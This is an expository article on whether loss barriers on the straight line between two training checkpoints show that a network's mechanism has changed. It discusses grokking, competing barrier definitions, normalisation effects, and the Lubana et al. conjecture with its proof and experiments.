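# Loss barriers between training checkpoints as evidence of a change of mechanism

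## The question and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function whose answers depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, and researchers then test the network on examples not used in training. Performance on both sets usually improves together. But some small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition (addition in which the sum wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock) answer the training examples correctly early on, stay near chance on unseen ones for a long time, and then get most of those right within a short stretch of further training. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, value it as an object of study because it separates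 in time the fit to the training data and visible success on new data, which normally happen together.

There are two competing interpretations of the late jump. The first is that a new mechanism has replaced an old one, because the network had stored the training answers and now works answers out by a rule. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) gives a geometric version of this interpretation, in which the network moves from a memorising "basin" to a generalising one.

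On the other reading, the network improved gradually and the jump comes from the metric. Accuracy counts an example as correct only when the network gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong answer. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 20 to 40 per cent while that of the most probable wrong answer stays at 30. The score on that example goes from zero to one when the right answer overtakes the wrong one, and if this happens on many examples at about the same time, the accuracy curve jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that thresholded metrics can produce apparent jumps of this kind. It advises experimenters to also report continuous quantities such as cross-entropy, which falls smoothly as the probability of the right answer rises.

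Neither reading covers every case. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations. They call it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. They also describe a mixture of the two readings. In grokking, a generalising mechanism can grow slowly while the network still relies on memorisation, and the score jumps only when the new mechanism dominates and the old one has gone. A *transition* is a short stretch of training in which some measured behaviour changes sharply, whatever happens inside the network.

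An accuracy curve alone cannot show which reading is correct, because both predict the same curve. Loss barriers have attracted interest as a different kind of evidence, which comes from comparing the weights before and after the transition.

### Loss as a landscape

If a network has a million weights, their values are the coordinates of a point in a million-dimensional space. Each point has a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are on a set of examples. Treating the loss as a height above each point gives a *loss landscape*. Training changes the weights in steps, which traces a path across this landscape, mostly downhill. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one step, so it is a single point on that path.

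A loss landscape depends on the dataset, so the same weights can have low loss on the training data and high loss on held-out data, as in a network that has fitted its examples but not yet generalised. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. They define a low-loss region as the set of all weight vectors whose loss on a given dataset is at or below a chosen threshold. The region is fixed by the architecture, the dataset, the loss function and the threshold, while the training procedure affects only the path a run takes. In their account, a grokking run enters the low-loss region of the training data early and reaches the part that overlaps with the low-loss region of the held-out data much later.

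The *linear path* between a checkpoint A from before a transition and a checkpoint B from after it is the set of weight vectors (1 − s)A + sB, for s from 0 to 1. At s = 1/2, every weight is the average of its values in A and B. The networks between A and B are computed from these two checkpoints and need not have occurred during training. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss on this path exceeds a straight line between the losses at A and B, though authors differ over the exact formula. For example, if the loss is 0.2 at A and 0.1 at B, the straight line is at 0.15 halfway along. If the averaged network has a loss of 1.15, it is 1.0 above the line, so the barrier is at least 1.0.

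A loss barrier lies on the straight line between two checkpoints, and training seldom follows a straight line. The run may have reached the second checkpoint by a curved path on which its loss never rose much, so a barrier is not a record of what happened during training.

### Straight lines and curves

In a horseshoe-shaped valley with a ridge between its arms, a walker can follow the valley floor from one tip to the other without climbing, but the straight line between the tips crosses the ridge. Whether the tips lie in the same region depends on whether curved paths count or only straight ones. The literature on loss landscapes uses both definitions, sometimes under the same name.

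Two trained networks have *mode connectivity* if some path of low loss, possibly curved, joins them. A "mode" here is one of the low places in the loss that training finds. *Linear mode connectivity* is the special case in which the straight line between the networks has no appreciable barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) made the linear case a standard tool in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, where they describe such networks as lying in the same "linearly connected minimum". In the matching strict sense, a *basin* is a set of weight vectors in which a barrier-free straight line joins every pair. The tips of the horseshoe are in the same valley, but the straight line between them crosses a barrier, so they are not in the same basin.

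The two notions also differ in whether connections can be chained. A low-loss curve from A to B and another from B to C together form a low-loss curve from A to C. Low-loss straight lines from A to B and from B to C don't guarantee a low-loss straight line from A to C, because that line passes through points that are on neither of the other two. A run can therefore have no barrier between consecutive checkpoints but a large one between the first and the last, so whether a barrier appears can depend on how far apart the chosen checkpoints are.

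If a region is defined by curved low-loss paths, a network that groks would rarely count as having moved to a new one. Once the network has fitted its training data, its training loss mostly stays low, so the run itself roughly traces a low-loss curve from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, apart from the gaps between steps and occasional spikes. Tian and colleagues go further and conjecture that, for one modular-addition task, all the weight vectors with loss below a small threshold form a single connected region. They also caution against confusing this kind of connection with the linear kind.

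*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives a reason for it. Barrier-free straight lines typically require either that the two models share an early part of their training or that someone has first aligned their internal units, while a search for curves requires neither. Two checkpoints can therefore be in one region by the curve standard and in two by the straight-line standard. Only the straight-line standard matters for the inference from barriers, and the term "basin" does not always imply it. Cullen and colleagues rank basins by a quantity that describes the loss surface close to each solution, which does not by itself determine the loss on the line between two solutions.

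### What counts as a mechanism

The other term to define is "mechanism". *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the features of the input on which a model's predictions depend. For example, one image classifier may recognise a boat by its shape and another by the water around it. Both can do equally well on ordinary photographs, but a picture of a boat on a lawn would tell them apart. Test examples built for this purpose are called *diagnostic data*. The paper also proposes a criterion called *mechanistic similarity*, which counts two models as similar if the same set of changes to the input leaves the loss of each unaffected.

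Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the internal organisation of a network's activations (the values that its parts compute on the way to an answer), and of the operations on those values, that together produce some behaviour. A mechanism is usually described as a *circuit*, which is a portion of the graph of the network's whole computation. The circuit's nodes are components of the network, or features that the network represents, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

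Modular addition shows how far these two senses can diverge. Suppose one network has stored a table of sums and another computes them by a rule. Each network needs both numbers, so replacing either number while keeping the old answer as the label raises the loss of both networks. If the two numbers are the only features in question, the networks have the same mechanism in the feature sense, although their circuits have little in common. However, two models that react differently to the same altered input must differ somewhere in their computation, even if only in the strength of a few connections.

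This matters for grokking, where the dispute is about whether a circuit that computes a rule has replaced one that stores a table of answers. Lubana and colleagues describe the link between barriers and mechanisms in terms of features. Anyone who applies that link to a change of circuit is using "mechanism" in a different sense, and needs a further reason to think the link still holds.

### The inference set out in steps

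With these terms fixed, the reasoning from a barrier to a change of mechanism takes the form of an argument with three premises:

1. There is a barrier between the earlier checkpoint and the later one, and it is not an artefact of the way someone measured it.
2. Two models with the same mechanism have no barrier between them, once one has removed the symmetries of the architecture.
3. What holds for separately trained models also holds for two checkpoints of one run.

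Therefore the mechanism changed between the two checkpoints.

The argument is valid as long as "mechanism" keeps the same meaning throughout and the measured barrier is one that remains after removing symmetries. How convincing it is then depends on its premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

The qualification about symmetries is needed because many different weight vectors compute exactly the same function. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not its outputs. This is called *permutation symmetry*. Halfway between a network and a reordered copy of itself, each unit is an average of two units that may do unrelated jobs, and the averaged unit may do neither job. There can therefore be a barrier between two networks that differ only in the order of their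 hidden units.

With that exception, the claim that models with the same mechanism have no barrier between them is the contrapositive of a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues. They conjecture that if no barrier-free line can join two minimisers, even after allowing for symmetries, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar. The inference depends mainly on this conjecture, which covers only minimisers, meaning weight vectors whose loss on a given dataset is below some small number.

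Because of that restriction, extending the claim from finished models to checkpoints requires a separate premise. A checkpoint from before a grokking transition is a minimiser on the training data but not on the test data. In other transitions, where the loss is still falling on all the data, the earlier checkpoint may not be a minimiser on either. Unlike separately trained models, checkpoints of one run also share a starting point and a long stretch of training. This could help the inference, since the units of the two networks are less likely to have changed places. It also means that a regularity found among separately trained models has to hold among closely related ones. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) compared checkpoints along straight lines to study training runs in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, and they distinguished the claim that a run had moved over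 a barrier from the stronger claim that it had escaped from one local minimum to another.

Even if every premise is granted, the argument shows only that the mechanism changed at some point between checkpoints A and B. It does not show exactly when the change happened, what the old and new mechanisms are, or whether the change caused the jump in test accuracy.

A second claim often accompanies this one, that if there is no barrier, the mechanism has not changed. This is logically equivalent to the converse of the first claim, that every change of mechanism produces a barrier, and none of the three premises implies it. It would need the further premise that models with different mechanisms always have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues say explicitly that their claims do not rule out barrier-free lines between dissimilar models, and Barez and colleagues write that a barrier between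 two checkpoints suggests different mechanisms, while the lack of one does not guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.

"Suggests" expresses a weaker and probably more realistic version of the inference, in which barriers are merely more common between models with different mechanisms than between models with the same one. The two claims are then no longer independent, because if finding a barrier makes a change more probable, finding none must make it less probable. The two effects can differ greatly in size, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that barriers appear in 30 per cent of pairs with different mechanisms and 1 per cent of pairs with the same mechanism, and that the initial probability of a change is 50 per cent. Finding a barrier raises that probability to about 97 per cent, but finding none lowers it only to about 41 per cent.

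## How a loss barrier between two checkpoints is measured

The first premise of the inference is that a barrier exists and is not an artefact of the way someone measured it. Researchers who look for barriers share a basic procedure, although they differ over the details:

1. Choose two checkpoints, A and B.
2. Choose several values of s from 0 to 1, usually evenly spaced, and for each one build the network with weights (1 − s)A + sB.
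3. Compute the loss of each of these networks on a fixed dataset.
4. Subtract a baseline that depends on the losses at A and B, and take the largest difference.

The procedure takes little compute because it involves no further training. *AlphaWiSE* (2026), which presents a method for averaging checkpoints of models that keep learning from new data, uses 11 loss evaluations per pair of checkpoints. The only strict requirement is that the two checkpoints contain the same list of weight arrays with the same shapes, since otherwise some weights would have no counterpart to be averaged with.

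Whether a barrier appears can depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares pre-training methods that replace large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. It measures barriers between consecutive checkpoints of one run, for example between steps 1,000 and 2,000, then between 2,000 and 3,000.

### The choice of baseline

Let L(s) be the loss at position s on the line, so that L(0) is the loss at A and L(1) the loss at B. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two endpoint values:

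max over s of L(s) − ½[L(0) + L(1)]

They state this for classification error, the share of examples that the network gets wrong, but others use the same formula for loss. Entezari and colleagues proposed a different baseline in 2021, and later papers such as *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) have adopted it. They subtract the height of the straight line, or chord, between the two endpoint losses at the same position:

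max over s of { L(s) − [(1 − s)L(0) + sL(1)] }

Gotmare and colleagues use a stricter criterion than the previous section's definition of a loss barrier. They count a barrier only if L(s) is greater than both L(0) and L(1) at some point on the path. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) studied lines from a network's untrained state to its trained state. They use the loosest criterion, counting any stretch where the loss rises as a barrier, however low the loss is there. This criterion depends on the direction of travel, since a fall in loss from A to B is a rise from B to A.

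When the two endpoints have the same loss, the mean, the chord and the higher endpoint all equal that loss, so the first three definitions agree. This was roughly the situation Frankle and colleagues had in mind, because they compared two copies of a network that had both finished training. Two checkpoints on either side of a transition may have very different losses, and then the definitions disagree.

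Suppose the test loss falls in a straight line from 4.0 at A to 0.05 at B. The highest loss on the path is 4.0, at A, and the mean of the endpoint losses is 2.025. The mean-based barrier is therefore 4.0 − 2.025 = 1.975, although the loss never rises. The chord-based barrier is zero because the loss follows the chord exactly. The mean-based barrier is always at least half the difference between the endpoint losses, so measuring it on test loss across a grokking transition will show a barrier whatever the shape of the path.

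Real training runs can produce nearly straight declines of this kind. Gotmare and colleagues trained an image classifier, lowering the learning rate in steps, and drew lines between checkpoints from around those reductions. The training loss fell almost linearly along all three lines. They reported no barrier, but the mean-based formula would have given one for each line.

The chord-based definition also has a weakness, because it can give a positive barrier even when the loss falls all the way from A to B. This would happen if the loss in the example were 3.8 at s = 0.2 and the curve were straight on either side of that point. The chord's height at s = 0.2 is 4.0 − 0.2 × 3.95 = 3.21, so the barrier would be 3.8 − 3.21 = 0.59. It would be positive only because the loss falls more slowly at first than the chord does.

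A plateau makes the problem worse because it can produce a large chord-based barrier even when the loss never rises. If the loss stays at 4.0 until s = 0.9 and then drops to 0.05 at s = 1, the barrier is about 3.56. Vlaar and Frankle found such plateaus between the untrained and trained states of ResNet-18, an image classifier, where the loss stayed flat along much of the line and fell only near the trained end. A positive chord-based barrier between unequal endpoints therefore shows only that the averaged network has a higher loss than linear interpolation between the endpoint losses would predict. Showing that there is a hill requires the stricter criterion of Gotmare and colleagues.

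The dispute over baselines matters less on data where both checkpoints have low loss, which in grokking means the training data. The conjecture behind the second premise covers only pairs of checkpoints that both have low loss, so a barrier on the training data also fits the argument better than one on the test data.

### Humps below the endpoints

None of the formulas based on the endpoints can detect a rise that stays below the loss at both endpoints. Suppose that A and B both have a loss of 0.5, and that along the path between them the loss falls to 0.1 a quarter of the way along, climbs to 0.4 at the midpoint, falls to 0.1 again and returns to 0.5. The loss rises by 0.3 between the two low points, but its peak there is still lower than the loss at A and B.

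Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, introduced a measure that captures such humps. The *convexity gap* is the largest chord-based barrier on any part of the line. If BH(u, v) is the chord-based barrier between the networks at positions u and v, then:

convexity gap = max over u and v of BH(u, v), with u and v between 0 and 1

In the example, the gap is largest on the part of the line between the two low points, where the chord has a height of 0.1 and the gap is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The convexity gap is never smaller than the ordinary chord-based barrier, because the whole line is one of the parts it covers. It needs no extra loss evaluations, since the same grid provides the losses for every pair of positions. Juneja and colleagues used it to group fine-tuned text classifiers into clusters, and found that the ordinary barrier height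 gave weaker clusters.

They connect the measure to an "ε-convex" basin, which is stricter than the kind defined earlier. In such a basin, the loss of any weighted average of any number of its members exceeds the same weighted average of their losses by at most ε. This requires barrier-free lines between every pair of trained models, but such lines are not enough, because an average of three models can still have a high loss.

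This table compares the definitions on the four invented curves:

| Loss along the line | Excess over the mean | Excess over the chord | Rise above both endpoints | Any rise from A to B | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight fall from 4.0 to 0.05 | 1.975 | 0 | No | No | 0 |
| Same endpoints, 3.8 at s = 0.2 | 1.975 | 0.59 | No | No | 0.59 |
| Same endpoints, flat until s = 0.9 | 1.975 | 3.56 | No | No | 3.56 |
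| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | 0.3 |

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found curves of the last kind in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. Some averaged networks had a lower loss than both endpoints, but the loss had a hump between the local minima, where accuracy dropped. Their stated mean-based formula would miss this hump, so they propose measuring from the average of the local minima along the path, which gives 0.3 in the example. A curve with a single dip and no hump gets a barrier of zero. They apply this correction only "when appropriate", so a reader needs to know which of their values include it.

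Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found in *BUMP* that performance can also improve close to an endpoint. They took pairs of separately trained image classifiers, reordered the units of one network to match those of the other, and moved along the line between them. Test accuracy rose briefly before it fell towards the midpoint. For ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the standard width, the average gain over the nearer endpoint was 0.18 percentage points when they chose the position using the training data, and 0.23 points when they chose it using the test data, which they acknowledge is biased.

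The gain is small, but moving the weights in random directions did not produce it, and neither did moving them towards a scrambled network in which each weight was just as far from its counterpart as in the real one. Without the reordering, accuracy at the chosen position fell slightly. The gain was larger at intermediate stages of training, and reached about 1.5 points after the researchers removed 95 per cent of the weights.

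An endpoint may not be the best network in its neighbourhood, so the size of a barrier depends on where the measurement starts. A barrier measured from the best nearby point will be slightly larger than one measured from the endpoint. For these networks, the difference in error would be a fraction of a percentage point, which is too little to explain a large barrier but could matter for a claim that a path is perfectly flat. All the pairs came from separate runs, so the result does not establish that checkpoints from a single run behave the same way.

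### Training, test and diagnostic data

Whether the line between two checkpoints has a barrier can depend on the dataset used to measure it. Frankle and colleagues found almost identical results on training and test data for their smaller image classifiers. For Inception-v3, a larger classifier, the barrier between copies that branched late enough in training disappeared on the test data, but it never fell below their threshold on the training data in the range of steps they examined.

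Hepburn and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in small networks that had overfitted, meaning that they fitted the training examples much better than new ones. The training loss had a barrier, and training accuracy fell by about 80 per cent along the line. The test loss was high at the endpoints and only flattened out where the training barrier was, so anyone looking at the test loss alone would have missed the barrier. A network has also overfitted before a grokking transition, so there is a real risk of missing a barrier there in the same way.

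Lin and Wang's work on grokking shows that barriers in training loss and test loss can give different accounts of the same experiment. In one of their settings, they briefly changed the strength of a penalty on large weights during training, then compared the disturbed and undisturbed runs at the points where each first reached the same test accuracy. The barrier in test loss was close to zero for changes made at most stages of training. The barrier in training loss was large for early changes and dropped sharply for late ones.

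On diagnostic data, the loss can fall between two models instead of rising. Juneja and colleagues tested classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their diagnostic set contained pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it, so a model that relies on shared words gets them wrong. On the line between two such models, the loss on ordinary sentence pairs showed no large barrier, but the averaged networks had much lower loss on the diagnostic pairs than either original model.

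The barrier depends on the data used in training as well as the data used to measure it. Hepburn and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights on separate halves of a dataset, keeping the order of the image classes the same for both. With small batches of 32 examples, a barrier formed between the two copies when the network was deep, but not when it had one hidden layer. Larger batches or lower learning rates shrank the barriers.

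In simple networks without batch normalisation (a method of rescaling values inside a network), a barrier appeared when the researchers scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, but not when they centred them on zero. Adding batch normalisation removed the barrier. The experiments compared losses, accuracies, distances between weights and shared errors, none of which identifies the features that a network uses. Some of the barriers may therefore accompany a difference in mechanism, but it would be unsafe to assume so. If the data or learning rate changes between checkpoints A and B of one run, that change could contribute to a barrier.

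### Loss and accuracy

Cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the probability a network gives the right answer approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can produce a tall barrier. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) therefore proposes a barrier in accuracy instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Frankle and colleagues likewise use error and, to allow for noise, treat a barrier below 2 per cent as no barrier, a threshold that has no meaning for a barrier in loss.

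Loss and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In simple networks with three hidden layers, Hepburn and colleagues found no barrier in test loss, but the averaged networks were about 16 per cent less accurate than the endpoints, which they attribute to overfitting. For networks trained on different bands of light in satellite images, the barriers were near zero, but the averaged networks' average precision, a score related to accuracy, was up to 15 per cent lower.

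For example, suppose that each endpoint classifies 60 per cent of the test examples correctly, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on those and 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is about 2.77. Suppose also that an averaged network classifies 45 per cent correctly, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on those and 0.1 on the rest. Its average loss is about 1.68. The averaged network makes more mistakes, but its loss is lower because it is less confident in them.

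Juneja and colleagues saw a milder form of the same divergence, in which lower loss on the diagnostic data did not always come with higher accuracy. But where the averaged networks lay on a barrier in ordinary test loss, their accuracy on ordinary data also fell. A barrier in both loss and accuracy is better evidence that the averaged network has stopped working than a barrier in loss alone.

### The spacing of the grid

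A grid of s values gives only a lower bound on the height of the barrier, because the true maximum may lie between two grid points. Frankle and colleagues use 30 values, and Lin and Wang use 51. *AlphaWiSE* uses 11, so a barrier of zero there means that none of those 11 points lies above the chord. The grid could still miss a hump narrower than a tenth of the line.

*SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) evaluates the barrier only at the midpoint of a path because it is furthest from both endpoints. This makes sense for two finished networks with similar losses, but makes less sense for checkpoints on either side of a transition. On the invented curve with a loss of 3.8 at s = 0.2, the midpoint is only 0.37 above the chord, compared with 0.59 at the peak. A midpoint value can also be negative if the averaged network has a lower loss than the average of the two endpoint losses, while a maximum over the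 whole line cannot fall below zero.

Measuring small effects near the endpoints requires more closely spaced points. Kiss and colleagues drew their curves with 25 evenly spaced points, about 0.04 apart. For networks at 8 times the standard width, the position they chose from the training data was 0.0075, which is less than a fifth of that spacing from the endpoint.

### Normalisation and the collapse of variance

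An averaged network can fail because its internal values have shrunk. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, studied this in pairs of separately trained networks whose units they had first matched. Consider one unit in the first layer, and let X₁ and X₂ be its values in the two networks before the activation function, as the input varies. At the midpoint of the line, the unit's value is (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance V and a correlation of ρ, then:

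Var[(X₁ + X₂)/2] = ½(1 + ρ)V

With ρ = 1 the variance is unchanged. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4 between matched units in separately trained networks, which reduces the variance to 0.7V, a drop of 30 per cent. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but they expected the drops to compound in deeper layers, and their measurements were consistent with this. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the variance had fallen almost to zero by the last layer, so the network gave nearly the same output for every input.

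Their correction rescales and shifts each chosen unit so that its mean and standard deviation match a weighted average of those at the endpoints. If X is the unit's value in the averaged network at position s, the targets are:

mean(X) = (1 − s) mean(X₁) + s mean(X₂)

std(X) = (1 − s) std(X₁) + s std(X₂)

To apply it, they first record the means and standard deviations in both endpoint networks. After each chosen part of the averaged network, they then add a layer that standardises the values and rescales them to the target mean and standard deviation. They pass about 5,000 training examples through the network to estimate the current means and standard deviations, then freeze the estimates. Each added layer is then a fixed scale and shift that can be folded into the weights.

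For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the correction raised the midpoint's accuracy from 66.0 to 94.1 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent at the endpoints. For ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet dataset, accuracy rose from below 1 per cent to 56.5 per cent, which still left a barrier of about 20 percentage points. In both cases, badly scaled activations caused most of the original barrier.

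The type of normalisation layer in a network also affects the measured barrier. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's values with statistics from the current batch during training, but uses stored statistics in testing. These do not adapt to the averaged network, so the loss of variance can build up from layer to layer. Layer normalisation computes new statistics for each input, even in testing, which may stop the build-up. In one comparison of ResNet-20 networks at 8 times the standard width, the uncorrected midpoint reached 32.3 per cent accuracy with batch normalisation and 90.3 per cent with layer normalisation. After correction, the figures were 94.4 and 93.2 per cent. Two studies could therefore report very different barriers only because their networks use different normalisation layers.

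Checkpoints of one run may have less of this problem, because their units share a history and may be more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the first-layer variance falls by only 5 per cent. But if many units take on new roles during a transition, their correlations could be low, and the change that the barrier is supposed to detect would then be partly causing the collapse. The correction also takes the network off the line between the checkpoints, since the rescaled network is no longer a strict linear average, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. The corrected and uncorrected barriers therefore measure different things, and it is best to report both.

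### What to state along with a barrier

Readers can interpret a barrier only if the paper gives the training step and loss of each checkpoint, the formula for the baseline, the dataset, the values of s, and whether the height is in loss, error or accuracy. The paper also has to give the type of normalisation layer, any correction to its statistics, and any reordering of units before averaging. If it reports no barrier, it has to state how small a height counts as none and how much the height varies between runs. Frankle and colleagues, for instance, average over nine combinations of starting weights and data order.

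The full curves of loss and accuracy along the line, on both training and test data, are the most useful results to publish. Readers can use the loss curve to calculate the barrier under any of the definitions above, at the resolution of the grid, and see whether it comes from a hill, a plateau or a difference between the endpoints.

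## Whether a barrier shows that two models use different mechanisms

Even when a barrier is not an artefact of measurement, interpreting it as a difference in mechanism relies on the second premise. This premise is that two models with the same mechanism have no barrier between them after accounting for the symmetries of the architecture. It restates a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues, who support it with a formal definition of mechanistic similarity, a partial proof and experiments on image classifiers.

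### Similarity as shared invariance

The definition starts from an idealised model of how data are generated. Each example comes from a list of independent factors, z₁ to z_m. For a photograph of a boat, one factor might be the shape of the object and another the background. A generating process turns the factors into an image and a label, and Lubana and colleagues assume that the factors can also be recovered from the image.

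A *unit intervention* sets one factor to a chosen value and leaves the others alone. To apply it to an existing photograph, one recovers the factors, changes one of them, such as the background, and generates the image again. A model is *invariant* to an intervention on factor i if its loss stays the same, on average, when that factor takes random values:

L(original data) = average over α of L(data with zᵢ set to α)

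Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. The boat classifier that relies on shape is invariant to changes of background but not of shape, and the reverse is true of the one that relies on water, so the two are dissimilar.

Lubana and colleagues also argue that single interventions are enough to characterise a model, because a model that is invariant to each of two interventions must be invariant to both together. Their proof assumes that the model's output stays the same on every input, but the definition of invariance requires only that the average loss stays the same. Suppose that shape, background and colour each predict the label perfectly in a two-class dataset, and a classifier takes a majority vote of the three. If any one feature is randomised, the other two still outvote it, so the classifier is invariant to each of the three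 interventions. By the definition it depends on none of these features, yet randomising two at once would cause errors.

### What the conjecture claims

With this definition, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two minimisers of the loss on the same dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if no choice of architectural symmetries removes the barrier between them. In the abstract they write that they "demonstrate" this implication, and in the introduction they call it a result of their analysis, but in the body it is Conjecture 1, for which they offer experiments and a proof in a simplified setting. *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an earlier workshop paper by Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, claims to show the converse, that linearly connected models are mechanistically similar. The full paper allows for exceptions to the converse, which a later section covers.

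Other authors have often repeated the stronger wording. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) both describe the implication as demonstrated. Barez and colleagues (2026) still call it a conjecture, which is more accurate because the proof mostly concerns the converse.

### The proof for one hidden layer

The simplified setting is a network with a single hidden layer of N units, whose output is the average of the units' values:

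f(x) = (1/N) × [max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_N·x)]

Here w_j is the list of weights into unit j, and the unit is *active* on an input x if w_j·x is positive. Training changes these weights but not the output layer, which takes a plain average. The target output is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and the proof covers only networks that match these targets exactly on the training data.

The inputs contain attributes of different complexity, written K. An attribute with K = 0 separates the classes with a single threshold. With K = 4, its values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a network needs several thresholds to read the label from it. The argument then has three steps:

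1. If the line between two zero-loss networks has no barrier, the same units are active on the same training examples in both. Along such a line the output on each example has to stay constant. Each unit's value either changes in a straight line or bends upwards where the unit switches on or off. Since the output is a plain average, upward bends cannot cancel one another, so no unit can switch.
2. When several attributes predict the label perfectly, gradient descent (the standard method of training) finds a network that relies only on the simplest. Lubana and colleagues take this from earlier work on simplicity bias.
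3. Units in networks that rely on attributes of different complexity are active on different proportions of the inputs, so no reordering can make their patterns of activity match.

Two networks that rely on attributes of different complexity therefore have a barrier between them, however their units are reordered. So the theorem is that a difference in mechanism implies a barrier. The conjecture is the reverse, that a barrier implies a difference in mechanism, and neither statement implies the other.

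A remark attached to the proof comes closer to the conjecture. If two zero-loss networks have the same pattern of activity on every training example, then every unit stays on or stays off along the whole line between them. The output at each point is a weighted average of the outputs at the two ends, which both equal the label, so there is no barrier. This is correct for the simplified network. Proving the conjecture would also require showing that networks with the same invariances have the same patterns of activity, up to reordering, and the proof does not show this. Lubana and colleagues say that the remark extends to deeper networks, but there the line averages several layers at once, so the output is no longer a weighted average of the outputs at the ends.

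The evidence for the missing step comes from an experiment on networks with 512 hidden units, trained on 50,000 artificial examples containing a simple attribute (K = 0), a more complex one (K = 4) or both. Two networks that had learned the K = 4 attribute from different random starting weights had no barrier between them once their units were reordered to match. A network trained on both attributes relied only on the simpler one, and there was no barrier between it and a network trained on the simpler attribute alone. Networks that relied on attributes of different complexity had a barrier between them even after reordering. These results fit the conjecture, but they come from a few networks and one family of artificial data.

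The experiment also uses a rough measure of whether two patterns match, comparing the proportion of units active in each network on each input. Equal proportions don't guarantee that some reordering of the units would make the patterns identical, though Lubana and colleagues claim they do. Suppose each network has two units and there are two inputs. In one network, each unit is active on a different input, and in the other, one unit is active on both inputs while the second is never active. Half the units are active on each input in both networks, but no reordering makes the patterns match.

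The theorem itself has a more serious problem. A plain average of such units is a convex function of the input, so its value midway between two points can't exceed the average of its values at those points. With K = 4, the middle band belongs to class 1 and the bands on either side of it to class 0. A network that relies on this attribute alone and outputs 0 on both sides therefore cannot output 1 in the middle. Learning the rule requires some negative output weights, but these can make the bends in step 1 cancel, so the argument for that step fails. Taken literally, then, the theorem does not cover the pair of attributes in the experiment that illustrates it. Its conclusion may still be true, but most of the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

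### Experiments with planted cues

Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard image datasets so they could build networks whose mechanisms differed in known ways. In CIFAR-10, whose small images show ten kinds of object, they drew a box three pixels wide at a position that depended on the correct label. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, both the colour and the position of the box depended on the label. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing whose class corresponded to the image's label. The cues are much easier to learn than the objects, so networks tend to rely on them.

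Four versions of the test data then show what a network relies on. The first keeps the cue, the second removes it, the third randomises it so that it usually points to the wrong answer, and the fourth keeps it but swaps the underlying image for one of another class. A network that relies only on the cue does well when the image is swapped and badly when the cue is randomised, while a network that has learned the objects does the reverse.

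The first experiment compared networks trained with and without cues, using the ResNet-18 and VGG-13 architectures. Accuracy collapsed on the straight line between them, even after the researchers reordered one network's units to match the other's, but it stayed high along a curved path. Like the theorem, this experiment starts with a known difference in mechanism and ends with a barrier. It shows that barriers can accompany such differences, but testing the conjecture also requires pairs of networks with the same mechanism, to see whether barriers appear there too.

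A second experiment supplies some of these pairs and resembles a comparison of two checkpoints more closely. The researchers trained networks on images with cues, then *fine-tuned* them, which means that they continued training on different data, here images without cues. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and compared each network before and after fine-tuning:

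| Fine-tuning | Barrier on images with cues | Response to the altered test images |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium learning rate | No | Similar before and after |
| Large learning rate | Yes | Different, since the network now ignores the cue |
| Any rate, if the cue had matched the label in every image | Yes | Different |

The original training explains the last row. If the cue always gave the right answer during that training, the network had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had to learn a new mechanism when trained on images without cues, whatever the learning rate.

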